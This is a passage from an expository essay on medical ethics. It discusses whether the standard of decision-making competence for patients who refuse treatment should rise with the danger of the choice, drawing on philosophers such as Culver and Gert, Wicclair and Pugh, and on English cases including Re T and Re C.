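The first is a severely depressed man on a psychiatric ward. Several antidepressants have failed. He wants to die, so he has stopped eating and drinking, and he refuses electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), a treatment that induces a brief seizure with an electric current. He has no delusions. He knows that he will die without food and fluids, and that his doctors think his illness is probably reversible and ECT would be effective. He says that he used to enjoy life but no longer wants to be cured. His wife and children ask a court for guardianship. While they wait, he becomes so dehydrated that his doctors fear for his already diseased heart.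 His physician tells him that he will have a drip, under restraint if necessary, and the man doesn't resist.

Culver and Gert think almost everyone would approve of the drip, but they deny that the man is incompetent, since he understands and appreciates everything he needs to. To test this, they imagine that he feels slightly less hopeless that day and agrees to both the drip and the ECT. He has learned nothing and is no cleverer than before, yet nobody would question his consent. Then, just before the needle goes in, his mood drops and he refuses again. If the doctors now call him incompetent, they have to say how he could prove his competence while still refusing. If he could not, they are objecting to his decision.

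A defender of the usual principle could reply that the man fails to appreciate his situation. He knows he would probably recover but may be unable to imagine wanting to be alive. Buchanan and Brock do ask for this fuller kind of appreciation, which includes grasping what it would feel like to live with each outcome. But most people are poor at this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites psychological studies in which people mispredicted how future events would make them feel, and warns that such a demanding test would disqualify far too many people. A doctor could apply the test only to depressed patients, but would then need a reason to exempt everyone else.

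The other case is a depressed man who wants to live but hasn't been helped by medication. He accepts that ECT has at least a 60 to 70 percent chance of curing him, that its risks are very slight, and that without it he has a 20 to 30 percent chance of dying. He is simply terrified of it, and although he calls his fear stupid, he can't bring himself to sign the form.

Culver and Gert count him as competent too, and would overrule him. This is the easier of the two cases to accept, because treatment would give him what he says he wants. It also does less damage to the principle they are attacking, the ban on hard paternalism. Someone who shared Feinberg's later view could treat him without abandoning the ban, on the grounds that a man gripped by such a fear has not chosen voluntarily enough. The man who wants to die is much harder to accommodate, because the doctors reject his aim as well as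 his way of pursuing it.

### When a competent patient may lose

Culver and Gert hold that the drip is justified because the refusal is seriously irrational. Put simply, they define an irrational decision as one that hurts the person pointlessly. More exactly, a decision is irrational if the person has no adequate reason for it and knows, or should know, that it will cause or raise her risk of death, pain, disability, or a loss of freedom or pleasure.

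A reason is a conscious belief that the decision will help the person making it, or somebody else, avoid a harm or gain a good. It is adequate if the benefit makes up for what the person suffers. It is rational to have a leg amputated to stop a bone cancer from spreading, but irrational to do it to get rid of a slightly painful wart, because the relief doesn't make up for losing the leg. People rank harms differently, so Culver and Gert treat any reason as adequate if a significant group of competent people would consider it adequate.

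Forced treatment is itself a harm, so it is justified only when the refusal is so irrational that treatment would still be the better course once that harm is counted. Culver and Gert think that, in practice, only the threat of death or of serious and permanent disability meets this condition.

| The refusal | If the patient is competent | If the patient is incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, or mildly irrational | The doctor must respect it | A surrogate decides, but may override the patient only if she clearly refused because she didn't understand and would have preferred the results of treatment |
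| Seriously irrational | The doctor should overrule it | The doctor should overrule it |

Competence matters in the top row but not the bottom, and even in the top row an incompetent patient's refusal stands when nobody can tell what she would have chosen if she had understood better. This is why Culver and Gert claim that incompetence is neither necessary nor sufficient for overruling someone. Competence matters most when patients consent, because doctors seldom offer treatments that it would be irrational to accept.

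Under these rules, Candura's decision would have stood, as it did in court. She understood her choice, and many competent people would think her reasons for it adequate. She would not have had to show more ability than a patient who agreed to the operation.

The weak point is the test of whether a patient's reason is adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient on long-term dialysis who can't have a transplant and would rather die than continue treatment. People disagree deeply about how much suffering makes such a refusal reasonable, and a patient with unusual values needs protection most when few others share them. According to the encyclopedia entry, Culver and Gert consider a patient who fears ECT incompetent, whereas in 1990 they call him competent but would still overrule his refusal. The objection applies either way, since the patient gets the treatment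 he refused.

Anorexia nervosa raises a harder problem for the test. Culver and Gert have the advantage that they can let doctors feed the young women who valued thinness above life without having to invent an ability the women lack. But if these women are competent, and enough of them consider thinness a good reason to starve, they may be the "significant group" that makes the reason adequate. Culver and Gert don't say how large the group must be, or whether illness disqualifies its members.

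Culver and Gert answer Buchanan and Brock's fear that doctors would abuse a power to overrule competent patients. They argue that doctors and courts can learn to use a carefully defined term, and that "dangerousness to self without compensating benefit" could replace "irrational" if that word invites prejudice. They add that American states already hospitalise people against their will on grounds of mental disorder and danger, and that almost none of the statutes mention competence. They predict that a rule openly allowing doctors to overrule competent patients would leave those patients freer than they are now. They offer no evidence for this prediction, which depends largely on whether doctors who had to write "competent but overruled" in the notes would do so less often than they now write "lacks capacity".

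### Two cases against a moving bar

Culver and Gert raise two further cases against Drane's scale, though both also apply to Buchanan and Brock's account. In one, a depressed doctor falls ill, wishes to die and refuses all treatment. He understands his options as well as the people treating him do. At first, his illness is disabling but not life-threatening, so he passes the middle test on the scale and his colleagues respect his refusal. When the illness gets worse, he must give reasons that link his refusal to his values. If he won't, or if his reasons are too private, he now counts as incompetent, even though his beliefs, motives and intentions are the same as they were a week earlier.

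In the other case, two doctors examine a patient with puzzling symptoms and recommend more tests. The patient understands what they tell him, including that they disagree about what is wrong. He says he is in no pain and would rather wait. The doctors agree entirely about his mental state and differ only about his physical condition. One thinks waiting is fairly safe and calls him competent, while the other thinks it could kill him and calls him incompetent.

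Something similar happened to the woman with anorexia whose assessors found she had capacity after a therapist lowered the estimate of her choking risk. A patient in this position can't defend her competence by showing how well she thinks. She would have to win an argument about her diagnosis, the one subject on which her doctors know more than she does.

The case of the two doctors is a weaker objection to a moving threshold for competence than the case of the worsening illness. If competence depends on danger, then one of the doctors is wrong about the danger and therefore about the patient's competence, which is an ordinary factual mistake. Culver and Gert's deeper assumption, which the case of the sick doctor shows more clearly, is that a person can't gain or lose competence unless something about the person changes.

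### Competent enough for what?

The philosopher Ian Wilks rejected that assumption. Schöne-Seifert quotes him as holding that competence depends partly on a person's qualities of mind and partly on the risks and benefits of the options. Similarly, a man who is strong enough to carry a suitcase may not be strong enough to carry a piano, even though his strength hasn't changed. Whether someone is competent enough also depends on the task, so it can change when the task does.

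Culver and Gert could agree with all of this, since they also say that people are competent to make particular kinds of decision. They deny only that a decision's danger is part of the task. Carrying a piano takes more strength than carrying a suitcase because the piano is heavier. But a priceless vase weighs no more than a cheap copy, so anyone strong enough to carry the copy is strong enough to carry the original.

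Yet a museum would be right to choose its porters more carefully for a priceless vase, because it cares how often they drop things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a cooking student who can make a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or, in an examination, losing a place at chef school. One failure in ten is acceptable at home but may not be in the examination. The entry concludes that people who ask more of her there seem to be concerned with protection, not with ability as such. That is fair, but "good enough" often includes how much failure one can tolerate. One can correctly say that a driver is good enough for a quiet road but not for a school bus.

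Schöne-Seifert answers by looking at what patients have to do. A dental patient must be able to see that a filling carries little risk and what that means for her, which takes the same basic skill as seeing that brain surgery carries a great deal of risk. Someone who lacks this skill can't reliably tell a trivial decision from a grave one. In Schöne-Seifert's view, even complicated treatments seldom call for more than this, because the patient needs to know her chances, not how the surgery works. If the patient can't follow, the doctor has probably explained it badly.

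This is persuasive about the kind of skill the patient needs, but it doesn't settle how reliable the patient must be. An ordinary person who understands risk still misjudges it sometimes. Schöne-Seifert needs a reason for accepting the same rate of misjudgment about fillings and brain surgery, and hers is the moral one that ordinary people have a right to make both decisions, even if they get them wrong. The comparison with strength shows only that competence could vary with danger, not that it should.

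### More evidence or more ability

The philosopher Joseph DeMarco argued in 2002 that the standard of competence should stay fixed regardless of risk, but that assessors should demand clearer evidence that a patient meets it when her choice is riskier. He applied this approach to two amputation cases and thought it worked better than a sliding scale. Schöne-Seifert, who recommends the same policy, quotes his complaint that paternalism is too controversial "to be buried in a concept of competence".

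Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, distinguishes having the ability to decide from passing a test for it. The bioethicist Tom Douglas had proposed raising the pass mark when a patient refuses treatment, because the patient may die if a refusal is wrongly respected. Pugh objects that this would overrule a greater number of competent patients, who also have more to lose when a decision may shape their whole lives. Better evidence can reduce both wrongly respected and wrongly overruled refusals.

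Pugh adapts an example from the official guidance on English capacity law. Elliot has agreed to move into a care home after long talks with his daughter. He then breaks his leg and tells the hospital staff he won't go back to the home. The nurses think he is confused and depressed. A specialist in old-age psychiatry might find that he isn't depressed, which would stop the nurses from wrongly overruling him. His daughter might report that what he is saying contradicts everything he told her before, which would be a reason to talk to him further before accepting his refusal. Such inquiries take staff time, can distress the patient, and may damage his trust in his own judgment. Pugh therefore reserves the most thorough ones for the most dangerous choices.

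Wilks objected to this approach, arguing that a teacher who sets an easier exam has lowered the standard, even if she tells herself she is only checking less carefully. Pugh replied that an easier exam lets some students pass who haven't learned the material, but doesn't change what it is to have learned it.

A calculation helps to show who is right. Suppose that a hospital wants to let a trainee check prescriptions alone, provided that her error rate is below 1 percent. It has her check some under supervision, and for simplicity each check is independent of the others. If her error rate is *p*, the chance that she makes no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The hospital can be 95 percent confident that her rate is below *p* once that chance falls to 5 percent, which takes about 3/*p* checks:

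- About 300 checks without an error show, at 95 percent confidence, that her rate is below 1 percent.
- About 3,000 checks without an error show, at the same confidence, that it is below 0.1 percent.

Moving from 300 checks to 3,000 requires more ability as well as more evidence, because the hospital now wants a trainee who is ten times as reliable. To get more evidence about the original standard, the hospital should keep the limit at 1 percent and allow up to 20 errors in the 3,000 checks, which would still show that her error rate is below 1 percent. The table compares a trainee who comfortably meets the 1 percent standard with one who only just misses it.

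| Test | Chance of passing with an error rate of 0.5 percent | Chance of passing with an error rate of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 checks, no errors | 22 percent | 5 percent |
| 3,000 checks, at most 20 errors | 92 percent | 3 percent |
| 3,000 checks, no errors | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The longer test that allows some errors does what Pugh wants. It passes far more trainees who are good enough and slightly fewer who aren't. But Wilks is right about a hospital that demands a longer perfect record. To be 99 percent confident that a trainee's error rate is below 1 percent, the hospital would need about 460 checks without an error, and the better trainee would manage that only one time in ten. The official standard would still be 1 percent, but in practice a trainee would need a much lower error rate to be likely to pass.

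Doctors can make the same mistake. If a single odd answer is enough to fail a frightened patient, each further interview gives her another chance to fail, and more thorough assessment becomes a stricter standard. An assessor who wants better evidence without raising the standard has to let later interviews correct earlier findings of both competence and incompetence.

Patients also can't provide evidence on this scale. Nobody decides about an amputation 300 times, and someone who is confused in the evening may be clear in the morning. However thorough the assessment, some patients' competence will still be in doubt when the decision is due. Pugh would have the assessor keep gathering evidence for as long as it is worthwhile, but at some point one side must get the benefit of the doubt. If the patient keeps her decision unless others show that she is incompetent, the threshold stays the same.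 If she must prove her competence to keep it, but only when her choice is dangerous, then patients whose competence is in doubt are treated much as they would be under Buchanan and Brock's threshold.

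## Whether someone can be competent to accept but not to refuse

If a more dangerous choice requires more ability, a patient can lose her competence just by changing her answer. Candura agreed to her amputation twice and changed her mind both times. Her doctors expected her to die without the operation, so on Buchanan and Brock's version of the threshold account she needed much less ability to agree than to refuse. If her ability lay between the two levels, she was competent whenever she agreed and incompetent whenever she refused, although her understanding of her illness had not changed.

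### Wicclair's objection

In 1991 the philosopher Mark Wicclair turned this result into an objection. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. On the threshold account, a patient needs more ability to be competent when her choice is more dangerous.
2. Accepting a treatment is sometimes safe when refusing it is deadly.
3. So some patients have enough ability to accept a treatment but not enough to refuse it.
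4. But accepting and refusing are two answers to one question, and a patient who is competent to give one answer is competent to give the other.
5. So the threshold account is mistaken about competence.

Buchanan and Brock admit the third step, and it follows from the earlier worked example. In that example, if a mistake would do 5 units of harm, a patient could err up to 22 percent of the time and still be competent, but if it would do 20, the limit was 7 percent. If wrongly accepting an operation would do 5 units of harm and wrongly refusing it would do 20, a patient who errs 10 percent of the time is competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it.

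The dispute is therefore about the fourth step. Pugh quotes the philosopher Neil Manson, who accepts it because he thinks a rational decision about a treatment requires understanding what happens without it. A patient who doesn't realise that gangrene will kill her can't sensibly refuse or agree to an amputation. Another philosopher, John Harris, called the idea of being competent only to consent "palpable nonsense".

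Brock answered Wicclair in the same issue of *Bioethics*. He argued that a patient who accepts treatment must have reasoned differently from one who refuses it, or both would have reached the same decision. Since assessors examine the reasoning behind the actual decision, they may find it good enough in one case and not in the other.

A patient may reason well when she accepts treatment and badly when she refuses it, but that doesn't help the threshold account much. Suppose a woman agrees to surgery because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, then refuses it the next day because a voice has told her that the surgeon is an impostor. A doctor could respect her agreement and not her refusal without appealing to the danger of refusing. A fixed standard of competence would give the same result, and it would also disqualify her if she agreed to surgery because the voice told her to. Brock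 needed to show that equally good reasoning can be enough to accept treatment but not to refuse it.

His reply works better against Culver and Gert, who tell assessors to ignore the patient's actual decision and ask only whether she can make decisions of that kind. Den Hartogh sides with Brock here. He agrees that an unwise decision never proves incompetence by itself, but he doesn't see why general ability should settle the matter when she may be unable to make this particular decision because of how it differs from others of its kind.

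### A safe option and a risky one

Wilks (1997), in *The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence*, tried to describe a genuine case of being competent to accept but not to refuse. He considers a choice between a safe option with a modest benefit and a riskier one with a larger benefit. Recognizing that the safe option is good may take much less insight than recognizing that the risky one is better. Wilks argues that someone with only the lesser insight is competent to accept the safe option but not the risky one. He finds the same structure in Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case God exists.

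A retired man choosing where to put his savings could be competent to accept an option but not to refuse it. He can see that an insured bank account is a good place for them, but he can't read the accounts of his nephew's company, so he can't tell whether its shares would be better. It seems natural to call him competent to choose the bank account but not to turn it down for the shares.

However, the shares in this example are harder to understand as well as riskier. If the nephew offered him a coin toss to double his money or lose it all, he would understand the offer, and the risk alone would be no reason to think he couldn't decide about it. When Wicclair returned to the dispute in 1999, he suspected that riskier decisions only seem to require more ability because they often require more complicated thinking.

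Cale (1999), in *Continuing the Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence*, objected that Wilks confuses competence to perform a task with competence in performing it. If the retired man buys the shares on a hunch, he has chosen badly, but it doesn't follow that he was unable to choose. Cale concluded that Wilks had found no real case of asymmetry and had not explained how a standard that varies with risk could balance a person's autonomy against other people's wish to help.

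Wilks's reply, also from 1999, uses an example to separate danger from difficulty. A moderately reliable acrobat might sensibly walk a tightrope with a safety net below but would be foolhardy to try it without one. Wilks thinks it is correct English to call her competent to walk the rope with the net and not competent to walk it without. The walk is equally hard both times, as long as the height doesn't frighten her.

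Manson raised two objections to the acrobat example. First, being good at walking a tightrope is different from being able to decide whether to walk it, and a patient needs the ability to decide. Second, walking with a net and walking without one are two tasks, whereas a patient who accepts or refuses treatment is answering a single question. The second objection is harder to answer, because Wicclair's objection depends on there being only one question.

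### Cake or death

Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or Death?*, takes an example with a single decision from a routine by the comedian Eddie Izzard, in which an inquisition run by the Church of England offers its prisoners a choice of cake or death. The choice is easy, but choosing wrongly would be fatal. Lawlor thinks it reasonable to let almost anyone choose cake, but to require much more ability from a prisoner who chooses death.

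He also thinks that much of the dispute is a misunderstanding, because people use "asymmetry" for at least six different things.

| What might differ between accepting and refusing | Lawlor's view |
|---|---|
| How much ability the patient has | It is the same either way, and he knows of nobody who claims otherwise |
| How much ability she needs | She can need more to refuse |
| Which option she can choose | No difference is possible, because a person with one open option has no choice |
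| Whether doctors may act on her answer | Deceptive if they already know her level of ability and would overrule a refusal; acceptable if they have not yet assessed her |
| Which legal rights she has | The same as for doctors |
| How carefully others check her competence | They may check a refusal more carefully, and can tell her so in advance |

This exposes a gap in the fourth step of Wicclair's argument. A patient has the same ability whether she accepts or refuses, but it takes a further argument to show that this ability must be enough for both. Lawlor is right that critics often show that the ability is the same and then assume that it must be enough for both.

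Wilks admits that his defence is less useful to doctors than it sounds. If they have already found a patient competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, they will go along with a yes and overrule a no, so in asking her to choose they are only pretending to offer a choice. Before an assessment, the offer can be genuine. Wilks describes a 76-year-old man whose nurse offers him a treatment. If he accepts, nobody will make a special effort to test his competence, but if he refuses, the staff will test it thoroughly. The nurse could explain this beforehand without misleading him.

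The cake example may not even require two standards. Lawlor imagines a prisoner with poor English who asks for death because he likes trying new things and thinks it may be less fattening than cake. This man doesn't understand the question, so even the lowest standard could not make him competent to answer it. Lawlor would still give him cake if he asked for it, because it wouldn't matter if he were incompetent. But that reason applies to every prisoner who asks for cake, so people can grant the request because it is harmless, without judging the prisoner competent by a low standard. Schöne-Seifert takes the same view of the severely demented patient who accepts antibiotics.

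### Whether danger bears on ability

Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022) responded more bluntly to Lawlor in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*, repeating their earlier charge against him that it is senseless to set a higher standard of competence for a riskier choice. Douglas (2022) summarises their reasons in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*. They suspect that the acrobat example relies on confusing competence with safety, since a net makes her safer but no more skilled. They also want an explanation of why risk should matter, which intuitions about acrobats and cake can't provide. A harder decision may need more ability, but many dangerous decisions are easier than many safe ones.

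The philosopher Tom Buller had made a similar point in 2001. If a person is competent to make one decision but not another, some difference between the decisions has to explain it, most obviously their complexity or difficulty. Risk doesn't explain it, because a patient has to consider how likely a harm is and how bad it would be whether the risk is high or low. A 10 percent chance of death is no more complicated to consider than a 10 percent chance of a rash.

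Two of Lawlor's critics nevertheless want harm to count in judgments of competence. Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young (2022), in *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence*, accept Buller's point that danger doesn't make a decision harder. But they argue that an assessor often can't tell from a person's thinking alone whether she is incompetent. They discuss C, an Englishwoman who refused dialysis. Psychiatrists described her thinking as rigid, black and white, and catastrophic. The climate activist Greta Thunberg has also said that she sees things in black and white, and she is plainly competent to make her decisions. They conclude that the harm C would suffer separates the two cases, and that an assessor should ask whether an unusual way of thinking has caused a severely harmful choice.

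This gives harm a role without treating it as a kind of difficulty, but Wicclair's objection still applies. If C had agreed to dialysis while thinking just as rigidly, her doctors would have had no harmful choice to explain, and she would have counted as competent.

Douglas offers a different explanation, using his distinction between the ability that makes a decision autonomous and the ability a patient must show in a test. Doctors can't be certain how much ability a patient has, or which theory of autonomy is correct, so they will make mistakes wherever they set the pass mark. They usually offer only treatments that they think will help. If they wrongly honour an incompetent patient's acceptance, she will probably still benefit, but if they wrongly honour her refusal, she will probably miss a treatment that would have helped her. Douglas therefore thinks they have reason to set a higher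 pass mark for refusals, even if an autonomous refusal takes no more ability than an autonomous acceptance.

Invented numbers help show how far this argument goes. Suppose doctors offer a beneficial treatment to 2,000 patients, of whom 200 are not competent. Five percent of the competent patients and 30 percent of the others refuse.

| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1,710 | 90 |
| Not competent | 140 | 60 |

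Ten percent of all the patients are incompetent, compared with 40 percent of those who refuse. A refusal is therefore a good reason to assess a patient's competence but a poor reason to overrule her, since most patients who refuse are competent. Doctors who assess only refusals will miss 140 of the 200 incompetent patients. On Douglas's argument, this is acceptable because those 140 get a treatment that helps them.

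Suppose that the usual test wrongly passes 12 of the 60 incompetent patients who refuse and wrongly fails 9 of the 90 competent ones. With a stricter pass mark, the test wrongly passes 3 and wrongly fails 27. The stricter mark protects 9 more incompetent patients but overrules 18 more competent ones, so it is worth adopting only if wrongly honouring a refusal is at least twice as bad as wrongly overruling one.

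Douglas shows that wrongly honouring a refusal is worse than wrongly honouring an acceptance, but this doesn't show that someone can be competent to accept a treatment and not competent to refuse it. Wrongly overruling a refusal is also worse than wrongly overruling an acceptance, because only the patient who refused is treated against her will. Because both mistakes are more serious when a patient refuses, Pugh would look for better evidence of her competence without changing the threshold for it.

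Pugh also explains why the acrobat is a poor model for a patient. Not falling off is part of being a competent tightrope walker, but a patient can be competent to decide and still choose unsafely, since the point of counting someone as competent is to let them make choices that are bad for them.

Pugh considers two ways a defender of Lawlor could try to make competence depend partly on how safe a choice is. One is to claim that autonomy matters only because people usually know what is good for them, so a dangerous choice deserves less respect. But that can't explain why others should respect the choice of a man who smokes while admitting that it is bad for him, an example Pugh takes from Ronald Dworkin. The other is to let concern for a patient's welfare outweigh her autonomous choice, which is hard paternalism. Pugh's argument should persuade anyone who ranks autonomy above well-being. Buchanan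 and Brock don't, so he has shown that their view commits them to hard paternalism but hasn't given them a reason to abandon that view.

### Authority over the whole choice

Den Hartogh thinks Wicclair was right about authority but drew too broad a conclusion about competence. Doctors look for a threshold because they want to know whether a patient can settle the question of her treatment. If she can't settle it by refusing, she can't settle it by accepting either. Doctors seldom notice this because they presume that patients who accept are competent and don't assess them. But once they assess a patient and find her incompetent, the finding applies whether she accepts or refuses.

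This rules out dividing authority over a choice into authority to accept and authority to refuse, but it still allows a higher standard for the whole choice. Authority doesn't depend on what the person decides, but it usually has limits. A patient may sensibly trust her doctor when he recommends one medicine over another, but not when he warns her about earth rays. Likewise, she may have the authority to choose among three treatments, including some that are clearly not the best for her, and lose it when someone adds a fourth that would do her much more damage.

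On this view, the patient in the worked example faces the same 7 percent limit on errors whether she accepts the operation or refuses it, because one of the two options is deadly. She errs 10 percent of the time, so she is not competent to do either. If her surrogate consents to the operation and only safe questions remain, such as which of two similar anaesthetics to use, the standard is lower and she can answer them herself.

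So a supporter of the threshold account can avoid Wicclair's objection only by giving up part of the account. Buchanan and Brock let a patient with little decision-making ability consent to a low-risk procedure that would save her life. On den Hartogh's version, consenting requires as much ability as refusing, because she would die if she refused. If her doctors know she lacks that ability, they must find a surrogate to approve a procedure that nobody opposes, which may delay it.

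Authority can also be divided in a way that den Hartogh's argument doesn't exclude. A shop might let a junior clerk approve refunds on her own but require her to refer any refusal to the manager, who then decides. Many jurisdictions have a similar rule for adolescents, and Manson defends it without claiming that they are more competent to accept treatment than to refuse it. A hospital could adopt the same rule for some adults. A patient would then have authority to choose between having an operation and leaving the decision to her daughter, but not to decide whether the operation goes ahead. A doctor could honestly tell her this, provided that her daughter hadn't already made up her mind.

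### Why ability alone may not fix the line

Anyone who thinks ability alone should determine authority has to say how much ability is enough. Den Hartogh argues that nobody has done this without appealing to some other value.

If all that matters is a person's control over her own life, and the consequences are her own affair, then competence should require only the ability to tell two options apart and pick one. A badly confused patient who insists that it is her life would have to get her way. Hardly anyone accepts so low a standard. Feinberg could appeal to what the patient really wants, but this works best for simple mistakes, like the one made by the man on the bridge.

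A richer idea of autonomy seems to do better. It holds that a person's life is her own because she shapes it over the years according to roughly consistent values. Decision-making ability matters because someone who lacks it may fail to act on those values. For the same reason, it also matters how much a decision affects the shape of her life and how well it fits her lasting values. If autonomy in this sense sets the standard for competence, the standard should rise when more of her life is at stake. Such a variable standard is close to the one Roberts defends.

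The richer idea also changes how we explain the problem with some patients' decisions. A depressed man may reason well from values he rejects when he is not depressed. Den Hartogh would count that as a reason to give the man's decision less weight, but he denies that the man lacks ability, because competence concerns how a person gets from his values to a decision. The same may be true of some women with anorexia, who are often ambivalent about the value they place on thinness. Den Hartogh warns that doctors can easily slide from asking what a patient's lasting values are to asking what those values ought to be.

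His argument shows that nobody can choose a threshold by studying ability alone, but not that an assessor must weigh other values each time he applies one. When a legislature sets the voting age, it may consider maturity, fairness and convenience, but the official at the polling station only checks a date of birth. Schöne-Seifert's minimum for medical decisions can work the same way. She has moral reasons for setting it at an ordinary person's ability, but the assessor asks only whether the patient reaches it. Den Hartogh can reply that any fixed threshold will give the wrong answer in some cases. The choice is then between a rule that sometimes fails and assessors who may weigh things badly, and he concedes that their fallibility is the strongest argument for considering ability alone, at least in law.

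He is less convincing about Culver and Gert, who don't consider danger when judging competence but sometimes let doctors overrule competent patients. He claims that they differ only verbally from supporters of a variable standard, because both sides weigh ability and harm. But Culver and Gert's rules let doctors overrule a seriously irrational refusal however able the patient is, whereas Buchanan and Brock's account lets a patient with enough ability refuse whatever she likes. Culver and Gert would therefore let doctors overrule a brilliant, perfectly lucid patient who wants to die for no adequate reason, while Buchanan and Brock might not.

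### Dropping the verdict, or adding to it

Den Hartogh would drop the yes-or-no verdict and have doctors openly weigh the patient's ability, the harm, her values and how far overruling her would intrude on her life. Because he counts intrusion separately, he can treat a law requiring moped helmets differently from forced feeding, even if both prevent a death. He also rejects the rule that a patient should decide only when she judges her interests better than others would. That rule would let others take over whenever they felt sure she was about to harm herself, and would leave out her self-respect and her trust in them. On his view, a woman with dementia could keep some authority, including over some decisions that are harmful mistakes.

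Fogal and Schwan would also abandon the verdict in clinical ethics, though they leave open what the law should do. Their argument compares Hansel and Gretel, who have the same abilities but face different dangers. If Hansel's refusal is not autonomous enough to carry any weight, neither is Gretel's, because hers is no more autonomous than his. Since the amputation would be good for her too, doctors would then have no reason to respect her refusal. If her refusal does carry weight, so does Hansel's, and doctors who operate on him are overriding an autonomous decision for his own good. Fogal and Schwan think doctors should operate on him anyway and admit that they are overriding his decision.

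This argument works against people who want the threshold to vary with risk but also claim never to overrule an autonomous patient. It has less force against Schöne-Seifert, who wouldn't treat Hansel and Gretel differently because of risk. She would have to accept that both may refuse or that neither may, and Fogal and Schwan think either answer is wrong for one of them.

Fogal and Schwan want to replace the verdict with a measure of autonomy that comes in degrees and that psychologists have validated. Doctors would weigh a patient's score against the patient's values, the benefits and harms of each treatment, and fairness, and would record their reasons. Fogal and Schwan leave the design of the measure to later work. They also allow for a level, which most adults could reach, above which a patient's decision stands whatever the danger. For people above that level, their proposal would have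 much the same effect as a fixed standard of competence, and den Hartogh could ask them how they know where to set the level.

In 2022, Mark Navin and colleagues took the opposite view and proposed three kinds of capacity to refuse treatment. One is the familiar ability to compare the options. A patient who lacks it may still have the capacity to refuse because she has an overriding objection to a burden that every treatment involves, or an overriding goal that treatment would defeat. For example, a man with dementia may be unable to compare treatments for his kidney failure, but if he can't bear needles and they all involve needles, his refusal could still carry authority.

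This reverses the usual asymmetry, since the man may be competent to refuse but not to choose a treatment. The explanation is close to Wilks's, because knowing that an option is unbearable can take less insight than knowing which one is best. It also does not depend on danger, and the refusal may well be the deadlier choice. Fogal and Schwan sympathise with the aim but consider the proposal conservative, since each of the three kinds of capacity is still a yes-or-no matter that varies with risk and settles who decides.

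### What each side can still defend

Wicclair's objection succeeds against a bar that depends on whether the patient accepts or refuses, as long as passing it is supposed to give the patient authority over the choice. A supporter of the threshold account can still take danger into account in two ways. She can set one bar for the whole choice, as den Hartogh does, or she can keep the lower bar for acceptance and say openly that someone else will decide if the patient refuses. In both cases she should stop describing the result as a fact about the patient's mind. Hansel's doctor could truthfully tell him that he reasons as well as Gretel does, but that his illness is too dangerous for the hospital to rely on his reasoning.

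A supporter of the standing-capacity account can require the same level of ability for accepting and refusing, and still treat a refusal as a reason to check whether the patient has it. She can't claim that the nature of ability determines that level, so she needs a moral argument like Schöne-Seifert's for where she sets it. If Hansel has the required ability, she also has to decide whether his doctors may operate despite his refusal. Culver and Gert would let them operate if his refusal is seriously irrational, but would have them admit that they are overruling a competent man. Someone who rules out hard paternalism has to let him keep his toe, even though he will probably die as a result.

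## How law and the courts decide who is competent

A judge must decide, sometimes within hours, when a hospital asks whether it may operate on a man who refuses. English law is a useful example because its judges have made statements supporting both accounts of competence and its main statute has influenced laws in other countries, including Singapore and Ireland.

### Status, outcome and function

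In 1995, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, distinguished three kinds of test for competence (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, *Risk and Capacity*, 2024).

Under a status test, competence depends on the group a person belongs to. Carol, the 19-year-old who was too young to donate a kidney, failed one. A man under guardianship who signs a lease would also fail, even if he understands every clause. English law uses a status rule for medical treatment, under which a person's consent counts as much as an adult's from the age of 16.

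An outcome test treats an unwise choice as evidence that the person who makes it is incompetent. A doctor applies this test if he decides that a woman is incompetent because nobody in her right mind would refuse dialysis. The Law Commission rejected this approach, as the President's Commission had in the United States.

A functional test assesses what a person can do with the information about a particular decision. A man with schizophrenia passes if he can take in what his doctors say about his leg and use it to choose, regardless of his diagnosis or what he chooses. Both the threshold account and Culver and Gert's version of the standing-capacity account are functional, but they differ on whether he must be better at using the information when his life is at stake.

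### Two adults who refused treatment

Miss T was 34 weeks pregnant when she had a road accident in July 1992. Three days later she was in hospital with a chest infection, in severe pain and taking pethidine, a narcotic. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith, which forbids blood transfusions. After some time alone with her mother, she told a nurse, unprompted, that she didn't want a transfusion, and she repeated this before a caesarean that night. A doctor reassured her that transfusions were seldom necessary and that there were other fluids, though they worked less well. She signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. The baby was stillborn, and Miss T was soon unconscious on a ventilator and in need of blood. Her father and boyfriend went to court.

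The judge changed his mind about Miss T's competence within two days because a doctor changed his evidence. On the telephone, the doctor said she had not been fully rational when she signed. At the full hearing, he said she had understood his questions. The judge then found she had been competent, but he allowed the transfusion because she had not meant her refusal to cover a life-threatening emergency.

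In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal upheld the judge's order. Lord Donaldson, who gave the leading judgment, thought there was ample evidence that the patient had been unfit to decide, or that her mother's influence had invalidated her refusal. He also advised hospitals that an adult may refuse treatment for rational reasons, irrational ones or none, but that doctors must check that the patient's capacity matches the gravity of the choice: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

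That summarizes the threshold account, but the court didn't need it to decide the case, because the trial judge's finding about what Miss T had meant to refuse was enough.

C, the patient in the other leading case, was a 68-year-old man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia who lived in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon gave him at best a 15 percent chance of surviving unless he had his leg amputated below the knee. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. But the hospital wouldn't promise not to amputate later, so he asked the High Court to forbid it.

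*The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in a Singapore law journal, reports that C's own psychiatrist was sure he was incompetent, while an outside psychiatrist thought C's illness had reduced his capacity, but not by enough to outweigh his autonomy. Mr Justice Thorpe preferred the outside psychiatrist's evidence, partly because C's psychiatrist hadn't heard that the danger had receded. He thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her assessment of his mind.

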